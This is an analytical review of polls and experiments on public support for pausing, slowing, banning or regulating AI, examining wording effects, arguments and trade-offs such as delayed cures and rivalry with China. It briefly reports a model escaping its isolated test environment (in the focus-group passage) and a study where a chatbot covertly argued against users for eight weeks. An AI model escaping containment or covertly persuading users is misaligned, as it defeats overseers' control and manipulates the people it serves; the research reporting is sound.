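AIMS respondents supported bans almost as readily as slowdowns. 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a broadly capable kind of AI) that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Support for the two bans averaged 4.66 and 4.64 on the seven-point scale, about a quarter of a point below support for regulation that slows AI. People who supported slowing AI also tended to support bans (correlation 0.64).

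Campaigners could take this as evidence that people still support caution when the wording is stronger. But a global ban on large data centres is much more drastic than a publicity campaign for slower development, so one might expect a bigger difference in agreement. Many respondents may have considered both measures and liked both. Others may have agreed with each statement because of a general worry about AI, without thinking much about what the measure would involve. Average agreement doesn't show how many respondents were in each group.

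Later polls suggest that people do distinguish between these policies when they see them side by side. The CBS News poll of September 2026 found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but its headline result was that they wanted development slowed, not stopped. People who fear serious harm from AI therefore don't necessarily support stopping its development.

Naming a more powerful kind of AI in a question can make it easier for respondents to oppose it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,000 registered voters that Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, conducted in late September and released in October. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies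 building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control of it.

Those 58% did not necessarily support a ban. The question was about what companies should build, and someone can object to a project without wanting the government to outlaw it. People can also oppose superintelligence without expecting it to cause human extinction. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Even allowing for the different samples, many opponents must have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs or a loss of control short of extinction.

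Even before the recent arguments about pauses, support also depended on which technology a question named. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford, asked the same people about developing AI and about developing "high-level machine intelligence". According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, support for the second was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.04. Polls that compare a pause on "some kinds of AI" with a ban on superintelligence therefore change both the policy and the technology. The harsher word "ban" could lower support for the policy, while the less popular technology could raise it.

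### A moratorium on AI or on AI laws

"Moratorium" is the most confusing label because in American politics it can refer to opposite policies. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and many American polls that year used the word in this sense. A respondent who opposed that moratorium wanted to keep a way of restricting AI companies, while one who opposed the moratorium on AI development in the 2023 open letter wanted the companies to carry on.

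The AI Policy Institute avoided the ambiguity in June 2026 by asking likely voters directly who should make the rules. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passed a federal law, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely and 14% were unsure. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar states from regulating. This is evidence of support for regulation, but a headline saying voters had rejected an "AI moratorium" would give readers the opposite impression.

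Research papers can use "moratorium" for a different policy from the one polled. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models an international moratorium on superintelligence and argues that such an agreement serves a country's self-interest if the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough. As evidence that concern has spread to the public, it cites about 60% support for the six-month pause. That is reasonable evidence of concern, but support for a short pause doesn't imply support for an international halt with no fixed end.

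*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* says that a 2021 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger partly inspired the AIMS questions. Metzinger called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning the creation of artificial conscious experience. The survey instead asked about "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that 70% agreed. The survey didn't also test the word "moratorium", so it is unknown whether the change raised or lowered support.

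### The closest tests of wording

The GovAI survey included a wording experiment, but it varied the name of the technology rather than words such as "pause" or "ban". Respondents had an equal chance of being asked whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed, according to GovAI's *Appendix B*. Average agreement was 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots" than for "AI", and 0.09 points lower for "robots". These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146).

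However, careful management is hard to object to. In the US results, 82% agreed and only 6% disagreed, so even a powerful wording would have had little room to raise support. In a separate experiment in the same survey, the choice of "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" affected which of ten applications respondents thought used the technology, with social robots the only exception. A word can evidently change what people have in mind without changing their answer to a broad policy question, but this may not hold for a contested proposal such as a ban.

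The nearest comparison of verbs comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public about AI that might have experiences of its own. The public's average answers, where positive numbers mean agreement and negative ones disagreement, included these:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Average |
|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | −0.13 |
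| Governments should discourage its development and deployment | 0.30 |
| AI developers should never build it | 0.20 |
| AI developers should actively try to avoid building it | 0.37 |
| AI developers should implement safeguards now | 1.43 |

A proposal to "ban" AI that can have experiences scored 0.43 points lower than one to "discourage" it. The gap may reflect both the stronger verb and a difference in policy, since a government can discourage a technology through taxes or funding decisions and leave it legal. The actor mattered nearly as much, with people 0.33 points more favourable to developers never building such systems than to governments banning them, although a successful ban would have the same result. Safeguards were far more popular than any way of preventing the systems from existing. These averages may not apply to a pause on ordinary models, because AI that can have experiences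 raises questions about the treatment of the AI itself.

A pollster who wanted to compare "pause", "slowdown", "moratorium" and "ban" as names for the same policy would need about 6,000 respondents for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two. "Slowdown" would be difficult to include, because a policy that halts training isn't a slowdown in the ordinary sense. "Pause" and "ban" would be easier to compare, as long as the question stated the duration, since respondents might otherwise expect a ban to last longer.

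## Adding arguments, dangers or benefits to the question

In its first poll on the pause, YouGov quoted supporters' fears but not their critics' objections. To find out whether this had inflated support, YouGov included an experiment in its follow-up poll of 7–11 April 2023. That experiment remains the clearest test of whether arguments in a question change support for a pause.

YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 US adult citizens to three wordings. The first group read no arguments and said whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The second got the original question, with its introduction about the letter's signatories and their fears of "profound risks". The third read the same introduction followed by a reply from critics, who said the letter "overstated risks" and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits".

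| Poll | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Took no side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter's | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter's | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter's and its critics' | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | The letter's and its critics' | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

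Support was four points higher among people who read the letter's case than among people who read no arguments. With about 333 people in each arm, that difference has a standard error of 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to +11.5, so the letter's case could have raised support by 11 points, lowered it slightly or made no difference. YouGov had a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect close to 11 points, but only a slightly better than even chance of detecting one of eight points. Support was one point lower with the critics' reply than without it, with an interval from roughly −8 to +6. Weighting makes both intervals wider.

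YouGov concluded that the wording seemed "to have little effect here", though it is more exact to say that the effect was not very large. Some critics of the first poll suspected that its one-sided introduction had produced the result. If most supporters had only been reacting to the line about profound risks, support should have collapsed when YouGov removed it, but 57% still supported a pause, more than twice the share who opposed one.

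However, the experiment may understate the effect of mentioning danger. The questions about extinction came first, so even respondents whose question included no arguments already had an alarming one in mind. No group read only the critics' case, so the experiment doesn't measure how far support would fall if a question were as one-sided against the pause as YouGov's had been for it.

### Dangers mentioned earlier in a survey

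Concern about extinction from AI stayed at 46% when YouGov moved the extinction questions ahead of the one on the pause. But YouGov also asked about the end of humanity in general before mentioning AI, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, and did not ask people how concerned they were if they had called extinction from AI impossible.

Some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. For example, removing the earlier mention of "profound risks" could have lowered concern, while a list of nine ways for humanity to die out could have raised it.

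Another result from the same poll suggests that naming a danger does matter. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic and 46% about AI. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. But being concerned about an event differs from judging it likely, and people may simply find nuclear war easier to picture than an unexplained extinction.

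*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), the formal report on Rethink Priorities' April poll, found that people who thought extinction from AI was more likely were also more likely to support a pause, after adjusting for age, sex, party and other traits. But the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause and the least inclined to expect extinction. Women supported a pause more than men did, although they were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. So frightened respondents won't necessarily all support a pause, and many supporters must have had reasons other than fear of extinction.

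### Why Rethink Priorities found less support

Rethink Priorities' lower result could come from its more balanced text or from its neutral option, and YouGov's experiment helps to separate the two.

The presence of an opposing argument can't explain the gap alone, because the YouGov version that mentioned critics also had one and still got 60% support. But YouGov set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed critics, whereas Rethink Priorities put technology leaders on both sides and gave no number, to reduce demand effects (respondents giving the answer they think the researcher wants). A respondent who knew nothing about the issue might reasonably side with a thousand experts over anonymous critics, but would have less reason to favor either side if both included experts.

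The neutral option in Rethink Priorities' poll seems to explain only part of the difference between the two polls. It was chosen by 20% of respondents and another 4% didn't know, so 24% took no side, only about four points more than the 20% among YouGov respondents who read both sides. YouGov let respondents say they were unsure, and the neutral option seems to have attracted many people who would have given that answer. The option also doesn't explain why opposition was five points higher in Rethink Priorities' poll.

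If neutral respondents would otherwise have split like everyone else, the two polls are best compared by leaving out people who took no side. Support is then 75% in YouGov's critics' version and 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll, and the difference would have to come from the text, the panel or chance. If most neutral respondents were weak supporters, the neutral option explains more of the gap. A pollster could separate the effects of the text and the neutral option by randomly assigning people one of the two texts, with or without a neutral answer.

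Events between the polls probably explain little of the difference in their results. Elsey and Moss date their fieldwork to 14 April, three days after YouGov's follow-up ended, although an online version of their report also gives 21 April.

### Asking again after a video or an article

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, tested arguments longer than a single sentence. It asked 300 Americans recruited through Prolific whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Participants then watched or read a news item about the dangers of AI and answered again. About 50 people saw each item. The items included a CNN interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI experiments must pause, and Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a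 shutdown.

On average, the share answering "yes" rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the US government to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. These are among the few results on how arguments affect support for a pause, and the changes are much larger than the differences between YouGov's arms.

They are also much weaker evidence. No control group answered twice without seeing a warning, or after watching something unrelated. Participants who hear an expert call for a pause, and then immediately get the same question again, can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Some will change their answer to be helpful or to avoid seeming inattentive. The results don't show which participants did this and which were persuaded.

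A commenter objected to the small sample and pointed out that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and highly educated. The group replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is true of the average across all 300 people, but the sample is too small to compare news items. Support for a pause by laboratories reached 54% after the CNN and CNBC items and fell after a Fox News one, but with 50 people per item, the margin of error on each figure is about 14 points. A larger sample would also not have made up for the missing control group.

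The low initial support is surprising, because Rethink Priorities recruited from the same pool in the same month and found 51% support. The Existential Risk Observatory offered "yes", "no" and "maybe", and 37% chose "maybe" before seeing the news items. The items may mostly have moved people already leaning towards a pause.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable, because participants who want to please the researcher can report a change without having to remember their earlier answer. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants read material on catastrophic risks for three minutes on average. Afterwards 79% reported being more concerned and 80% reported being more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared answers from before and after a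 Harvard book talk in March 2026, but the respondents had chosen to attend, and the survey measured their view of the risk and its priority, not support for a pause.

An informal test by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, shows how misleading such reports can be. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3%.

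The researchers included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. People evidently call an argument compelling for reasons that have little to do with its content.

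Counterarguments seemed to matter more in this test than in YouGov's. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability estimates while seven raised them. In rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. But the first round had only 40 people, and the researchers compared successive rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw counterarguments. Probability estimates may also be easier to change than support for a policy.

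### Randomised experiments with longer messages

Later randomised experiments on arguments about AI were far larger. They measured support for developing or regulating AI rather than pausing it, so they are indirect evidence on polls about a pause.

One experiment, in May 2024, used a US online panel of 3,165 people. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The control group read nothing more, while the others also read a mock news article of a little over 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described risks in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.24.

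The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article on benefits had no detectable effect on support for regulation, although the researchers had expected it to reduce support. Readers of the article on risks agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This is the closest the experiment came to a question about a pause, since following the statement literally would halt new releases for a long time. But the researchers presented it as a principle and did not mention a halt, a law or any drawbacks.

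The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the control group had no article to rush through. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read. The effects also apply only to people who read with some care.

The length of an argument seems to affect how much it changes people's opinions. An earlier experiment used single sentences, much like those a pollster might add to a question. Support for developing AI was 58% with no argument, 59% among people who read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among people who read that it "could spell the end of humanity". These differences are about as small as those in YouGov's poll. The articles were longer and covered several harms at once, so they gave readers more reasons to change their minds.

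In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested political speeches instead of news. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced one by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The sample was large enough to detect even the 2.6-point effect, which YouGov would almost certainly have missed.

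The balanced statement is the most useful for judging polls, because pollsters often assume that presenting both sides doesn't change opinion. Here it shifted opinion more than half as much as pessimism alone did. Bad news may count for more than good news, as the articles in the 2024 experiment also suggest. But the politician in the balanced statement promised to protect workers as well as to promote AI, so some readers may have been responding to the promise rather than the argument.

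General support for intervention did not always lead to support for particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, but the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition, by about three points. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did.

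Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found an even wider gap between changing beliefs and changing policy views. They showed 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental costs, or nothing. All the answers ran from −100 to 100:

| Outcome | Average with no text | Effect of text on benefits | Effect of text on costs |
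|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

Beliefs changed about five times as much as support for regulation did, and the effect of the positive text on support for regulation could be due to chance. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity may already have favoured regulation for another reason, or may not trust the government to regulate well. If support for a pause responds the same way, a pollster who mentions danger will change how people feel about AI much more than how many of them want a pause.

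An argument had more effect on support for a policy when it closely matched that policy. The positive text was largely about AI making buildings more energy-efficient, and it raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. YouGov's line about "profound risks" was much vaguer. Describing a specific accident that a pause could prevent might have a bigger effect, though nobody seems to have tried this in a randomised poll.

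Brodeur and colleagues also attributed the same text to a scientist for some people and to a journalist for others. This made almost no difference to beliefs or policy views, which is a reason to doubt that mentioning "technology leaders" had much effect on answers to YouGov's question, although a thousand signatories might be more persuasive than one scientist.

### Which dangers make a difference

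Most questions on a pause refer to large dangers in general terms. Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or focus on harms people can already see.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about AI should focus on visible harms. They think people avoid reminders of death and find an AI takeover too remote from their own lives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, scored worst.

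Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages against each other by preference and didn't measure anyone's views before or after. A message could therefore come last in every set and still make people more favourable to a pause. Extinction, for example, was an unpopular campaign theme but could still change opinion. With three messages per theme, one bad sentence could also lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about AI as a therapist.

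Reading about catastrophic risks from AI changes at least one opinion, which is how capable people think AI is of causing a catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, and others read headlines about present harms, headlines about benefits, or nothing. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised ratings of this capability on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.

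The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants still considered more likely than catastrophe. Mentioning extinction in a poll question therefore probably gives respondents an additional worry without replacing their existing ones. Hoes and Gilardi reported effects only on perceived risks, so their results don't show whether the added worry would increase support for a pause.

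Rethink Priorities reached a similar conclusion by asking people to rate competing positions on AI. In its early 2025 survey, about 2,800 US adults rated statements from −3 (disagreement) to 3 (agreement). Average agreement was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses severe dangers and −0.3 for one that AI development should accelerate to gain its benefits. Rethink Priorities also tested two versions of a statement about ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy. Agreement averaged 1.4 among the half of respondents who saw the ethical concerns alone, and 1.0 among the half who saw a version that put those concerns ahead of more speculative harms.

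People were therefore less willing to endorse a present danger when that meant playing down a future one. Those who agreed with one warning also tended to agree with the others. None of the statements proposed a pause, and a person could reject acceleration but be content with the current pace.

Comparing AI with other dangers can also lower support. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When researchers later asked Americans who disagreed with the statement why they did, 36% said that other priorities were more important, and many mentioned the other risks in the statement. Some of them might have supported action on AI if the statement had not compared it with those risks.

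Campaigners may not have to choose one danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal participants turned a dial to show their reaction to messages as they heard them. The message that worked with both groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, and ended with future catastrophe. But Engagious was testing a case for safety guardrails, and dial reactions don't directly measure support for a policy. Without random assignment, the tests also can't show whether the order of the message mattered.

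### Arguments inside and outside a survey

Participants in all these studies read or heard arguments because researchers presented them. Outside a survey, most people can ignore a message or never come across it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) measured how much this matters for opinions on universal basic income. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their position for eight weeks whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation inside a survey moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The difference arose mainly because conversations about the subject were rare in normal use.

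A campaign for or against a pause would probably run into the same problem, so experiments with articles and speeches are likely to overstate its effect. The problem doesn't apply to a poll question, since everyone who answers has the argument in front of them. YouGov's 60% therefore estimates support among people who have just read a sentence or two from each side, while many voters may never have heard either argument.

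## Stating a price: delayed cures, lost growth or a lead for China

In YouGov's April 2023 experiment, support for a pause was only one point lower among respondents who also read the critics' warning about lost benefits. But the critics named no specific benefit, and they also argued that the letter exaggerated the risks, so the result doesn't show what people would give up for a pause. Other pollsters have since included the tradeoff in the choice they offer respondents.

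### Slow and right, or fast with mistakes

In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to work quickly and speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes. Axios concluded that the public would be happy to slow AI development.

This is weak evidence that people would accept the delay, because both options had a stated downside. Respondents with no interest in breakthroughs still had a reason to avoid mistakes. "Get it right the first time" is also an attractive promise, and it assumes that slower work produces better AI, which is much of what supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about. No respondents saw a version without the delay, so it's unclear whether mentioning it lowered the share choosing "slowly" from, say, 90% to 77%, or had no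 effect.

Gallup offered a similar trade-off and found an even larger majority. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The question presented slower development as a side effect of rules, so people who accepted it haven't necessarily asked for a slowdown. Data security is also popular for reasons that have little to do with the speed of AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June 2026 to choose between focusing on safety review and focusing on AI's opportunities, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose opportunities.

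A randomised study found a narrower preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI whose features the researchers varied at random. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%.

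If both proposals in a pair had the same aim, the aim couldn't affect the choice. That would have happened in half of all pairs if the researchers drew each feature independently, and safety would then have won about 62% of the rest. This is a clear majority, but smaller than in the Axios or Gallup polls. The comparison is rough, partly because the total includes India, where the preference for safety was modest, and China, where it could have been due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg also didn't tell respondents what they would lose if innovation came second, so their experiment doesn't measure how much people would give up for safety either.

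### Wanting both the cures and the pause

Supporters of a pause may find delayed medical treatment the hardest drawback to dismiss, because cures are what people most want from AI. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans from November and December 2025. Among respondents, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36%.

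In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 57% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, while 16% expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey covers both the benefits and the pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the results for 2,000 US adults, whom the firm surveyed from 29 September to 5 October. They first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. They then rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it:

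| Benefit of expert-level AI | Good reason to develop it | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | 8% |
| Education and health care regardless of location or income | 75% | 11% |
| Faster economic growth | 70% | 11% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | 15% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | 17% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | 17% |
| New institutions for cooperation | 57% | 15% |

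Later in the same survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety was proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If 83% of adults saw cures as a good reason and about 65% supported a pause, at least 48% must have held both views.

These people aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. They may see a good reason to develop expert-level AI without thinking it is sufficient, and between 59% and 64% of the same respondents called each of six risks a good reason not to develop it. A pause "until safety is proven" would also delay the cures, not give them up. Bryson Gillette found that more than half of adults thought developers should never build expert-level AI or should build it only after confirming it was safe and controllable. Only 17% wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.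 Respondents could also expect existing AI, or narrower systems that a pause would allow, to find the cures.

Many respondents may instead not have connected the two questions. They rated cures in one part of the survey and a pause in another, and the pause option mentioned only safety. A person could therefore support both without considering that a pause might delay cures.

Respondents who knew more about AI were more likely both to see a benefit in developing it and to have reservations about building it. Among people who scored highest on the survey's test of what AI can already do, 91% called cures a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of the lowest scorers. The highest scorers were also more likely to oppose building it at all or without proof of control (71%, compared with 45% of the lowest). Their favorite approach was regulation similar to that for pharmaceuticals,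 and an immediate pause wasn't in their top three. Among the lowest scorers, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a lighter approach. Testing new drugs before approval also delays treatment, and most people accept that. But a pause with no end date is harder to accept, because people have long experience of drug approval and expect it to end with a decision.

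Differences by age also suggest that low expectations of AI aren't the only reason people want caution. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30. Older people presumably have more to lose from a delayed treatment. But in the Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most likely to support slow development, at 91%, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. These are group figures from different surveys, so they don't prove that the same older people held both views.

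Warning respondents that a pause would reduce growth is probably less persuasive than warning them that it would delay cures, because fewer people expect AI to deliver growth. Only 19% in the Annenberg survey thought AI would have a positive effect on the economy, while 38% expected a negative one. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 70% saw faster growth as a good reason to develop AI, but people can value growth without believing that AI will produce it.

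Anthropic also asked people to choose the three things that would best ensure AI was developed in humanity's interest. Of those asked, 44% chose prioritising safety over growth and 27% chose slowing AI for safety. "Growth" could mean the economy's growth or the AI companies' own, and most people would lose nothing if the companies grew less. The 27% includes only people who put slowing AI in their top three, and others might also have accepted a slowdown.

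People may dismiss warnings about what a pause would delay or give up because they distrust whoever makes them. Participants in Engagious's focus groups heard the case for safety rules and an optimistic script against regulation. They didn't believe many of the script's claims about rapidly improving health, longevity, food production and the economy. A warning that a pause would delay those gains would probably have had little effect on them.

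### Falling behind China

A lead for China differs from a delayed cure because it could be permanent. How likely that is depends on what China does, which neither the pollster nor the respondent knows.

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered US voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead to China. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them favored it than opposed it. Swartz doesn't give percentages, so either majority could be narrow or large.

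In the March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's development of it. They still chose rules when they had to pick, which suggests some found the choice uncomfortable.

The Politico poll that Goddard reported found less support for caution, with respondents split on slowing AI down if it meant falling behind other countries. Change Research asked voters about stricter rules, which need not slow AI much, and described losing the lead only as a possibility. Either difference could explain why more of its voters accepted the trade-off.

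Pollsters can also present national security as a reason for caution. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could choose it for that reason. On another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to outpace China. Stopping every country would also keep China from getting ahead, so neither result measures how much of a lead people would give up. A December 2025 Fox News question on staying ahead of countries like China has the same problem. Eight in ten voters favoured care on that question (Balara,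 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

One poll directly measured how the threat from China changes people's answers. America's New Majority Project, a polling group founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allowed it. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred rapid development. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred rapid development, so the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

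As in the Existential Risk Observatory's test, there was no control group, so the true effect may be smaller. Respondents also heard nothing in between about the dangers of AI that might have moved them back toward caution. Even so, half still wanted limits. The result suggests that rivalry with China reduces support for caution by more than YouGov's critics did, but doesn't reverse it.

How much people say they value an American lead also depends on the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated its importance at six or more on a scale from zero to ten. Vigers and Lall reported that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too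 or not at all important. A rating of six out of ten may be closer to "somewhat important" than to "very", so many of the people RAND counted might give up the lead fairly easily.

Some Americans don't think the United States has a lead to give up. Pew found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, though many weren't sure. In Gallup's survey, 22% thought the United States was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 12% thought it was moving ahead. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans already underestimated both countries' AI research in 2018. The phrase "ceding America's lead" may suggest only a small loss to people who think the lead is already gone, or it may alarm those who fear falling further behind.

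### A worldwide pause or an American one

A pause gives China an advantage only if China doesn't pause too. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an argument in which the opponent keeps asking what happens if China carries on, and the supporter replies that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". The post also notes that the campaign group PauseAI primarily wants an international treaty that China would have to sign. A pollster who says a pause would help China is therefore asking about a policy that the best-known supporters of a pause don't propose.

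Respondents make the same distinction when they can explain themselves. In an online survey, 1,484 Americans recruited through Prolific said how far they supported "a pause on further AI research", without being told which countries would take part. More opposed it than supported it. In the comments, some said they would accept a worldwide pause but not an American one, because China would catch up. Others thought some countries would break any agreement by continuing in secret. Because commenting was optional, the comments can't be used to estimate how common each view was, but they show that two people with the same opinion could give opposite answers, depending on whether they pictured one country stopping or all of them.

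Specifying a worldwide pause wouldn't remove the concern about China, because people who expect China to cheat would still see it as an American pause in practice. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, including 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans.

Yet people can distrust China and still want an agreement with it. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066*, conducted in May 2026 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9% opposed it. In Engagious's focus groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. People may want a treaty because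 they distrust China and hope inspections would make it comply. Supporting negotiations is a much weaker commitment than supporting a halt to AI development on whatever terms the negotiators reach.

People are less enthusiastic about international control when the question doesn't mention China. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used the same RAND survey to ask whom people would most trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", but their odds of choosing the US government rose by more, so it's hard to call them internationalists.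 In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while respondents in five of the other six countries preferred international.

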